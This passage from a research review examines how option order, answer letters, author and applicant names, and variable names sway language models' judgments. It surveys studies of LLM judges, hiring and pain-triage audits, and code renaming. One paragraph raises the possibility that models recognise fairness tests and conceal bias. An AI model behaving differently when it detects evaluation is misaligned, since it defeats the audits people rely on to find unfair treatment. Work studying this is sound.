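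The formula assumes each judge has one fixed order effect, which is a simplification. In simulations where the effect varied from pair to pair, the typical error in estimating a judge's average effect rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Ignoring order gave an error of 0.68. Even a perfect correction would recover only the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

### Does it help to reason first?

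In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B compare answers with and without writing a short explanation first. Their prompts told the judges to avoid position bias and not to favour particular assistant names. For each order of the answers, they recorded the judge's preference on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities it gave to the possible verdicts.

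On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4o's preference by an average of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it explained itself and 0.087 when it didn't. With an explanation, the average squared change was 0.083, nearly the same as the average change. This is possible only if almost every change was close to 0 or 1, so GPT-4o's preference barely moved on most pairs and completely reversed on roughly 8 or 9 in 100. Without an explanation, the average squared change was 0.037, because GPT-4o made smaller shifts on more pairs.

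Wang and colleagues think this happens because writing an explanation commits the model to one line of argument. A judge that was unsure at the start then sounds certain, and a slight preference for one place can become a firm verdict. Something similar may have happened in the economic choices described earlier, where reasoning strengthened small models' position bias.

Explanations can still make a judge more accurate. When Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts from both orders, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better answer 74.2 percent of the time with explanations and 68.6 percent without. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate without them, scoring 90.5 percent compared with 88.6 percent. In another test, GPT-4o ranked seven answers at once and tended to favour earlier ones. This tendency was weaker when it compared the answers in pairs before writing its ranking, so intermediate steps seem to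 help with some tasks.

These experiments used models from 2024 and brief explanations, so they are limited evidence about models trained to reason at length. Such training doesn't guarantee that a very small model will judge consistently when the answers are reordered. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, was among the five most order-sensitive judges that Cai and colleagues tested.

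Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids order effects because the judge never sees the answers together. On RewardBench, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's best accuracy from 74.2 to 79.3 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5 to 88.0, presumably because a capable judge benefits from seeing both answers. Developers who want direct comparisons usually have the judge compare each pair in both orders.

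Scores also have label effects, because a number is a symbol that the model has to choose. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, and each number next to a multiple of five only 0.002. People like round numbers too, but a 99-point scale is much coarser than it looks if the judge mostly uses the 19 multiples of five.

### The name on the text

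The label "Assistant A" gives no information about who wrote an answer, but a judge may also see the name of a person, a country or a model. Researchers can test the effect of that name by changing only the stated author of the same text.

*Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether a statement's stated source changes how models rate it. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The researchers gave no source for some ratings, and for others attributed the same statements to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. Without a source, the four models agreed closely with one another. When the stated author was Chinese, all four gave lower ratings, and the drop was especially large for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which is Chinese.

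An author's identity can be relevant, as when a judge can't check a medical claim but knows that a doctor wrote it. Nationality is a much weaker reason to accept or reject a statement when the whole text is available, although a judge might interpret a remark about Chinese politics differently if told that the writer lives in China. The experiment measured agreement with single statements, so we can't infer from it how often naming an author would change which of two answers a judge prefers.

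A judge can favour its own work even when nobody names the author, because it may prefer the wording and style it would have produced. Pan and colleagues list this self-preference separately from position bias. To separate the effect of the label from that of the writing, a researcher could show a judge its own answer and a rival's under their true names, then with the names swapped, and then with no names. The swap would show whether the judge's preference follows the name or the text. If it follows the text, that text might simply be better, so the researcher would need human ratings or a known correct answer before calling the preference a bias.

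## Why do models lean towards certain letters and positions?

The term b in the judging formula measures how strongly a judge favours one position but doesn't explain why. Researchers have proposed four causes. A model may assign some letters a higher probability than others before it reads the question. It may find the right answer and then fail to match it with its letter. Language models also process earlier and later options differently, and their training data may favour certain letters or positions.

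Experiments that alter the prompt or the model give good evidence for the unequal starting probabilities and for the effect of processing order. They also show that finding an answer and finding its letter are separate steps. Failures between those steps could plausibly produce a lean towards a particular letter, but this has not been shown. The evidence on training data is mostly indirect.

### Letters with a head start

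"A" is a word as well as a letter, and it often begins an English sentence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that this was why small models favoured option A in surveys. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and randomized the labels and the order of the options. The small models then favoured I over A. When the researchers used labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew substantially, apparently because models choose by position when no letter stands out.

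A model's preference for a letter doesn't always determine its answers. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) measured how probable each answer letter was on control prompts, and all the models tested strongly favoured A. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, got nearly every question right when A was correct and nearly every question wrong otherwise. But the LLaMA models' accuracy did not differ significantly, whichever letter was correct.

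In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of the preference inside GPT-2. Like almost all language models, GPT-2 is a transformer, which processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward parts contain thousands of vectors that make some next tokens more probable and others less.

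In all four sizes of GPT-2, Li and Gao found vectors that pushed the model towards A. One vector in GPT-2 Medium mainly promoted tokens such as "a", "an", "another", "something" and "the", so it probably had more to do with ordinary English phrases than with exams. Editing such vectors reduced the bias, which shows that they caused many of the A answers. It also raised accuracy, but that means little because the test included only questions where A was wrong.

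Word frequency can't explain every lean, since some models favour C or D. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied letter preferences of any kind in 41 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 5 percent of a test's questions to estimate how much each model favoured each letter, then divided that preference out of the letter probabilities on the rest. Among questions whose answer changed with the order of the options, this correction made the spread of answers over the letters about a third less uneven. Assigning the estimates to the wrong letters made it about a third more uneven. The letter A always labelled the first option in these tests, so the estimates include any preference for first place.

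### From answer to letter

To answer with a letter, a model must work out which option is right and then match it to its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that this step can fail even when the model has identified the right option. They scored three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU, first by the letter the model preferred and then by the answer text it preferred.

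| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model scored above chance when judged by answer text but barely above chance when judged by letter, so it could identify some correct answers but rarely give their letters. It also did no better than chance on a test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a token named in the question.

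Lieberum and colleagues then studied the largest model with activation patching, which involves running a model on two prompts, copying part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. The model has 5,200 components, counting both attention heads (the units that make up an attention part) and feed-forward parts. They copied the outputs of 45 of these between questions with different correct letters, which recovered almost all of the model's performance at producing the other question's letter. Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it into the answer. These heads seemed to find the letter partly by its place in the list, but that explanation worked less well when the labels were random letters.

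*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to newer open models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the state at the end of the prompt after layer 24 was enough to switch the answer to the other prompt's letter. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and only switched to the right letters at layer 29.

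The researchers also tested the base version of Olmo at different stages of its training. They asked it questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and gave it four colours to choose from, each labelled with a letter. The model's accuracy rose from near chance to near 100 percent between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. It still did poorly on harder tests at that stage, so it had learned to match answers with letters before it knew many of the answers.

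Later studies have examined when each step happens. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying models' internals, found strong evidence that models first compute the position of the right answer and then look up the letter there. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal state, on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The probes could read the winning option's position right after the last option, but they could read its letter only close to the answer. Patching the signal that the probes used had almost no effect right after the last option and a strong effect at the last token before the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the early signal controls the letter.

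A model can represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave small and medium-sized open models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. When the models answered wrongly, a probe of their internal state still identified the right action about 32 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a random pick from the list. The researchers then pushed the internal state towards whichever action the probe had identified. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, although it also made some correct answers wrong. An equally strong push in a random direction corrected fewer errors.

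None of these experiments tested whether failed matching causes a lean towards particular letters. It plausibly does, because a model that fails to match its answer to a letter must still produce one, and it will then most likely produce a letter that was already more probable. Position could have a similar effect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures to recognise that a question calls for one of the listed candidates from failures to pick the right one. It attributes many of the second kind to a preference for recent text.

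### Why order changes the processing

When a transformer processes a token, its attention can draw on that token and earlier ones but not on later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this restriction, called the causal mask, keeps a model from looking ahead at the text it is learning to predict. As a result, two options in a prompt never get the same treatment. In the river question, with the Danube as option A and the Ural as option B, the processing goes as follows:

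1. At "Danube", the model can use the question and the letter A, but nothing about the Ural.
2. At "Ural", it can use the question and everything it has computed about the Danube, so it can already compare the two.
3. At the end of the prompt, it can use both options. Information about the Danube arrives directly and also through the Ural's tokens, which may have absorbed some of it.
4. The Ural is closer to the end of the prompt. Models keep track of order with position codes, which affect how strongly one token attends to another. The most popular kind, rotary position embedding, tends to weaken attention over distance, which favours the Ural.

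If the rivers swap places, the model compares them from the Danube's position instead. The design doesn't guarantee the same answer in both orders, so the model has to learn to give it. Wong and colleagues saw signs of the comparison in step 2. The internal state at an option's letter depended on whether the previous option was correct, information that isn't available at the first option.

According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the causal mask increasingly favours early text as information passes through more layers, while position codes counteract this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for how each layer adds its result to a token's existing information instead of replacing it. Together, these effects often produce a U-shaped curve, in which the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle. Across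 30 combinations of models and datasets, this theory's average error in predicting each token's influence was about 85 percent smaller than that of simpler versions.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the architecture. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Ziqi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the causal mask and position codes are the only parts of a transformer whose results depend on order. They made both independent of the order of the options and proved that the model's output was then independent of it too.

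This doesn't explain which position a model will favour. In the same study, Qwen1.5 models had to choose the better of two answers. The smallest, with 1.8 billion parameters, was right 36 percent of the time when the better answer came first and 66 percent when it came second. The largest, with 110 billion, was right 87 percent and 76 percent of the time, so it leaned towards the first answer.

The researchers also blocked attention between the two answers while leaving the position codes in place. Llama-3-8B then did better when the better answer came second (66 percent versus 56), as expected from the effect of distance, but Qwen1.5-7B did better when it came first (61 percent versus 52). The architecture makes position bias possible, but training must largely determine the direction of that bias.

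### Uneven training data and rewards

A model might learn to favour C if C is the correct answer more often than A in the exam questions it learns from. Zheng and colleagues considered this explanation but found no consistent lean within families of models trained on the same data, such as the four sizes of the first Llama. The same data could still affect large and small models differently. Zheng and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, including the contents and order of the data, the model's size and the training settings. Examples in the prompt can also change a lean. Llama-30B tended to avoid C when given no examples and to favour it when given five.

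Many chatbots also go through further training in which a reward model scores their answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent depending on the position of the correct answer. One of these models, DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option. A chatbot trained with such scores on multiple-choice questions could learn to prefer the letter that earns higher scores. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the preference for A was about as strong in base models as in models with further training, so rewards are unlikely to be its main source.

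Researchers could test either explanation directly by training the same model twice, once with correct answers spread evenly over the letters and once with them spread unevenly.

### Why close choices are the most vulnerable

As with the order effects of AI judges, a lean towards a letter matters most when the options are nearly equal. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of each letter as the model's preference for that letter multiplied by its preference for the option's content, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With two options,

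log-odds of A over B = lean towards the letter A + preference for A's content over B's.

Suppose the lean towards A is 0.5 in log-odds, which would give A a probability of 62 percent if the options were equally good. The lean raises the log-odds of choosing option X when X is labelled A and lowers them when X is labelled B. The table gives these log-odds, with the probability of choosing X in brackets.

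| Preference for X's content | X is option A | X is option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 (69%) | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 (45%) |
| 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 (92%) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 (82%) |

With a content preference of 0.3 for X, a model that takes the most probable answer picks X only when it is option A. With a content preference of 2, it picks X whether it is option A or B. The lean towards option A still changes the probability, so a model that samples its answers will pick X somewhat less often when it is option B.

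The 41 models that Ok and colleagues tested fit this pattern. The researchers compared questions whose answer changed when the options were reordered with questions whose answer stayed the same. In a typical case, if they took one question of each kind, the one whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85 percent of the time. They note that this correlation doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the changes.

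One of their examples is the question of what type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations of the options. When "electrical" was option A and "heat" was option B, A won by 56 percent to 44, a log-odds lead of only 0.24. When "light" was option A and "heat" was option D, A won by 68 percent to 32, a lead of 0.75.

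Treating a model's lean as constant is a simplification here too. If the lean were exactly the same on every question, subtracting it would stop answers from changing with the order, apart from ties. When Ok and colleagues subtracted an average lean for each model and test, about as many answers changed with the order as before. The lean may vary from question to question, or their estimates may have been too imprecise. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

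## Do people's names change what models decide about them?

Some employers use language models to screen job applications, which almost always include the applicant's name. Researchers test whether the name affects the decision by running a paired audit, in which they submit two cases that are identical except for one label, such as a name, and compare the decisions.

The method comes from field studies of human employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names common among White Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of the first group and 6.5 percent of the second. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies.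 *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate in that study by 2.1 percentage points.

An employer would be suspicious if the same résumé arrived twice under different names, so field researchers compare averages over similar applications. But a model with no memory of earlier conversations can judge the same résumé under both names, so researchers can see which decisions changed.

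### What a name carries

A person's name has no bearing on how well they can do a job. But while people associate the letters A and B with very little, they associate names with sex, ethnicity and class, and Keita and colleagues add education, income and citizenship to the list. If changing the name Emily to Lakisha changes a decision, the cause may be these associations rather than the string of letters.

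In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize the same résumés under different names, and found evidence that the names' associations affected the summaries. In seven of eight comparisons, the wording was less likely to change sharply between two names from the same racial group than between names from different groups. The difference in length between the names had no effect on how likely a sharp change was.

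Place names can also change what models decide. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of the people asking for it. Gemma 3n E2B, a small Google model, usually preferred people from richer countries, but it chose people from Georgia unusually often. In 40 percent of those cases it gave their closeness to the university as a reason, apparently because it had confused the country with the American state.

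### Fourteen models and a reversal

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models assessed one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

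The table shows seven of the models. The gap is the percentage of White-named candidates who got a yes minus the percentage of Black-named candidates who did. The last two columns count the pairs in which only one candidate got a yes.

| Model | Released | Gap (points) | Only White-named | Only Black-named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
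| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | 428 | 467 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by about as much as the employers in the larger field study. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, even after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points.

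Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then moved models towards neutrality. The reversal is clear in these data, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so we can't tell whether other models from that year also favoured White names. The move towards neutrality is doubtful because GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

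A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions within 2,803 pairs (nearly 12 percent), but the changes almost cancelled out. Race can't account for all of them. Two White names might have led to different decisions, and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same name. Gao and colleagues used temperature 0 and treated each answer as repeatable, but commercial services don't guarantee that.

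### Thirty-six comparisons and no clear difference

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) specified their main test before collecting any data. They gave five recent models 12 job applications, 12 credit applications and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, each under 40 different names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in groups of four.

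The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and each format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this, and no difference remained significant. For yes-or-no decisions on job applications, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points in favour of White names, with a plausible range from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names.

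This finding and Gao and colleagues' can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If it did the same in Vohra and Ravikiran's study and the other four models had no gap, the average over the five would be about 0.2 points, right at the edge of Vohra and Ravikiran's range.

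The studies also used different cases. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the model is close to undecided, as with the answer letters in earlier sections. Gao and colleagues used thousands of candidate-job pairs, so there were probably many borderline cases. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 résumés, and their range is so narrow that names could have changed very few of the decisions.

An effect may still exist even if it is no longer statistically significant after a correction. On a 1-to-5 scale, Black-named job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, with a range from 0.002 to 0.092. Both studies are consistent with a slight advantage for Black names in some current models, but not with an advantage for White names as large as the one among human employers.

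A model can also appear unbiased because it is bad at the task. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms on résumés and found that several of the apparently fairer ones could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. This is unlikely to explain Vohra and Ravikiran's results, since their models never ranked all four applicants equally when the applicants' qualifications differed.

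### Rating one person or ranking several

Vohra and Ravikiran tested an explanation for a long-running disagreement over whether models favour women and minorities. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured these groups, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but gave them lower salaries when considering one person at a time. Lukk suspected that the form of the question was responsible.

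To test this, Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on real fundraising appeals. Fourteen models rated each request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests against each other, and divided $10,000 among the claimants. The models favoured minorities when rating requests one at a time but placed some groups lower when ranking them. Both effects were small. Black claimants gained 0.09 points in the ratings, and the largest loss in the rankings was 0.067 places, for Asian claimants.

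Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage, and detected no difference between ratings and rankings. After collecting more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's for Black job applicants, but not in lending or triage. When they gave their five models Lukk's original requests, the effects were in the same directions as before but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also allowed ties, so part of Lukk's result may depend on making a model rank one person above another.

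Some other studies find larger differences when models are forced to choose, because a preference too slight to show up in a score can still decide between two equally good candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of similar CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, but the difference was negligible when they scored the same CVs one at a time. In AlDahoul and colleagues' pilot study, the models approved every request that arrived alone and showed preferences only when they had to refuse someone.

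Equal treatment of identical applications reveals little about how a model treats people who differ. In Lukk's study, models mostly split the money equally when the appeals were identical apart from the names, but the difference between racial groups grew from $36 to $121 when each person had a different story. One explanation is that models recognize the test and hide a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran's models described 89 percent of the groups with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias. But they also gave equal ranks to every group of applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so equal treatment may just be a sensible response to identical applications.

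Varying the stories risks giving one group weaker ones. This happened to Vohra and Ravikiran when they tried a new wording of their instructions. Black-named applicants seemed to score 0.42 points lower on the 1-to-5 scale, but a fault in the schedule had given them worse applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the new wording barely changed the gap.

### Summaries, salaries and pain treatment

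Many recruiters will read a model's summary of a résumé before they read the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues collected nearly a million such summaries, using 1,073 invented careers and names from eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three sentences of fact and a fourth on how well the person suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same under different names, while the fourth sentence usually changed little but occasionally changed a lot. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. The second phrase sounds more like something the person had done.

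Such differences affected later decisions. The researchers had a second model score each candidate's suitability from 1 to 10, with 6 as a pass mark. When the Gemma model read only the fourth sentence, the same résumé passed under one name and failed under another in 10.2 percent of comparisons. The figure was 4.4 percent when it read the full summary and 2.9 percent when it read the résumé itself. No group had a meaningful advantage in the scores based on the fourth sentence, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed the problem.

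However, of the cases in which the fourth sentence changed sharply with the name, 72 to 88 percent also changed sharply when the researchers ran the same name twice. Changing the name mostly added to instability that was already there.

In a November 2026 audit, Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries from résumés. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had each model act as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were higher for the male versions than for the female ones, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

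The versions of each résumé differed in wording as well as in the name line, which gave the candidate's name, title and pronouns. One candidate appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" one. On 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the wording and the name line separately. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases they tested, while the male name line raised it in only four. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

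GPT-4o-mini appears in both this study and Gao and colleagues'. It was more likely to offer women an interview but estimated lower salaries for them. This may be because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and women earn less than comparable men. A model could reproduce that gap without rating women as less capable, but an employer who used its estimates to set pay would still perpetuate the gap.

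The medical audit of the same month, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no reliable differences by patients' race or sex. Young and Matthews (2026) varied both in acute-pain cases, either by stating them or by changing only the patient's name. They used two names per group because an effect seen with one name could be peculiar to that name. In their larger study, 24 configurations of 17 models assessed these cases and 50 others written by clinicians. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

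The evidence on drugs is weaker. The smaller of the two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than who the patient was. The same White male reference patient received the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration.

### When the order of the list matters more than the people

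Vohra and Ravikiran found that an applicant's place in the list had the largest effect they measured. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that place in the list mattered more than demographic group, but it mattered at least about as much.

In Rozado's experiment, being listed first helped a candidate twice as much, in log-odds, as having a woman's name. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 models favored that position. Order mattered much more here than in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, perhaps partly because Rozado's CVs were closely matched, while theirs mixed strong and weak applicants. If an employer listed applicants alphabetically, this bias would favor people whose surnames come early in the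 alphabet.

AlDahoul and colleagues compared the effects of order and nationality on models' choices. In their first study, two people of the same academic rank asked for the same thing, one from the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and one from the Global South. The table shows the median rate at which each model chose the person from the South, across 12 combinations of request and rank.

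| Model | Northerner listed first | Southerner listed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% |

The three large models favoured the Southerner in either order. They were mostly responding to poverty, since the preference was weak or absent when both countries had the same income per person. Order made a difference of 47 points for Llama. Across all five models, being listed first multiplied the odds of selection by about 4.5.

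The second study offered four people of different academic ranks from the same country. Gemma's choices when they asked for the professor's CV were these:

| A | B | C | D | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postdoc | PhD candidate | undergraduate | professor | postdoc (97%) |
| professor | PhD candidate | undergraduate | postdoc | postdoc (96%) |
| PhD candidate | postdoc | undergraduate | professor | postdoc (100%) |
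| undergraduate | PhD candidate | postdoc | professor | postdoc (99%) |
| undergraduate | PhD candidate | professor | postdoc | PhD candidate (100%) |

The first four rows look like a firm preference for the postdoc, who appears once under each letter. In the last row, Gemma chose the PhD candidate, option B, every time. It also chose option B every time for papers and datasets, making 336 out of 336 decisions under that order.

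A fixed preference for certain letters can't explain this. The PhD candidate is B and the postdoc is D in both the second and fifth rows, and only the undergraduate and the professor have swapped letters. If Gemma had added a preference for each letter to a preference for each person, it would have favoured the same person out of the PhD candidate and the postdoc in both rows.

The effect of order also varied among large models. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, regardless of order. But when the four people asked for a dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the PhD candidate in three of the five orders, the professor in one and the postdoc in one.

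## Do the names in a program or a puzzle change how well models reason?

A short computer program usually has one correct result for a given input. Its variables hold the values it stores while it runs, and a programmer can rename them without affecting that result. Every occurrence of a name has to change in the same way, and the new name can't already be in use. This is called consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming.

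Here is one function in the programming language Python with helpful names, then blank ones, then misleading ones:

```python
def sale_price(prices, discount):
    total = sum(prices)
    saving = total * discount
    return total - saving

def f(a, b):
    c = sum(a)
    d = c * b
    return c - d

def age_gap(ages, share):
    oldest = sum(ages)
    youngest = oldest * share
    return oldest - youngest
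```

Given the list 10, 30 and the number 0.25, all three versions add up the list to get 40, subtract a quarter of that and return 30. A reader who trusted the names in the last version might expect 20, the age gap between a 10-year-old and a 30-year-old. `sum` stays the same in all three because it is a built-in Python function.

When the names in a program are changed consistently, a model's answer about what the function returns should stay the same, and any code it adds should use the new names.

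### Predicting what a program returns

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions. The model sees a function and an input and must write the exact output. The researchers used metamorphic testing, which compares answers before and after a change that shouldn't matter. They replaced the names in each function with random ones from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names were ordinary words that didn't fit the code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

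| Model | Original names | Random names | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9 | 47.0 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | −0.9 |

All 14 models did worse after the renaming, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Without GPT-5.2, the average loss was 2.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro's loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

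GPT-5.2's large loss probably has little to do with names. The model lost 22.8 points when the researchers rewrote the code in other harmless ways, such as turning one kind of loop into another, and 19.5 points when they changed only the inputs. It fell to 76.2 percent on the original programs and inputs when they added instructions about data types and error messages to the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored about 99 percent on the published questions with the published prompt, but between 76 and 80 percent on every variation. Exposure to the published questions in training could explain this pattern, but Spiess and colleagues did not test for it. They also ran the commercial models at their default settings, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering.

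### When the names point the wrong way

Random names mostly take information away. To find out whether misleading names also steer a model towards a particular wrong answer, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test called Face/Off. They kept each program's behaviour the same and gave it four sets of names:

- the original names
- similar names
- placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`
- names from an unrelated program, the donor

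In one experiment, each model received a program and two descriptions, one of that program and one of the donor, and had to choose the description that matched the code. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
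| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost equally well with placeholders, so they could find the right description without help from the names. But the donor's names misled them, and with those names they chose the wrong description for more than a fifth of the programs.

The models' written summaries showed a weaker version of the same effect. Summaries of a program with the donor's names resembled the donor's description more than they resembled a random program's, but they still resembled the correct description most.

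Shen and colleagues also had models finish partly written programs. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly completed a function that calculated how far numbers typically lie from their average. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers instead. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the name of an unfinished function is often the best clue to what its author wants. A human programmer might also have assumed that the name was right and the first line was a mistake.

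As a control, Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type (text, a number, a list and so on) was clear from the nearby code. They asked three models for each variable's type before and after replacing its name with a placeholder or a name that suggested a different type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Misleading names apparently do little harm when the answer is easy to find nearby. This test was also milder, though, because only one name changed and the others remained helpful.

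The researchers then tried to correct the models' reliance on names. They showed them examples of misleading names with correct answers, or told them that names might have changed and that they should replace them with placeholders before answering. Both methods improved some summaries, but the models still did better with the original names. Training smaller models on programs with placeholders had a cost. For CodeT5, a small model for code, it raised the score for summaries of misleadingly named programs from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered the score for normally named ones from 22.6 to 20.9. (The score measures overlap with a human-written description, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

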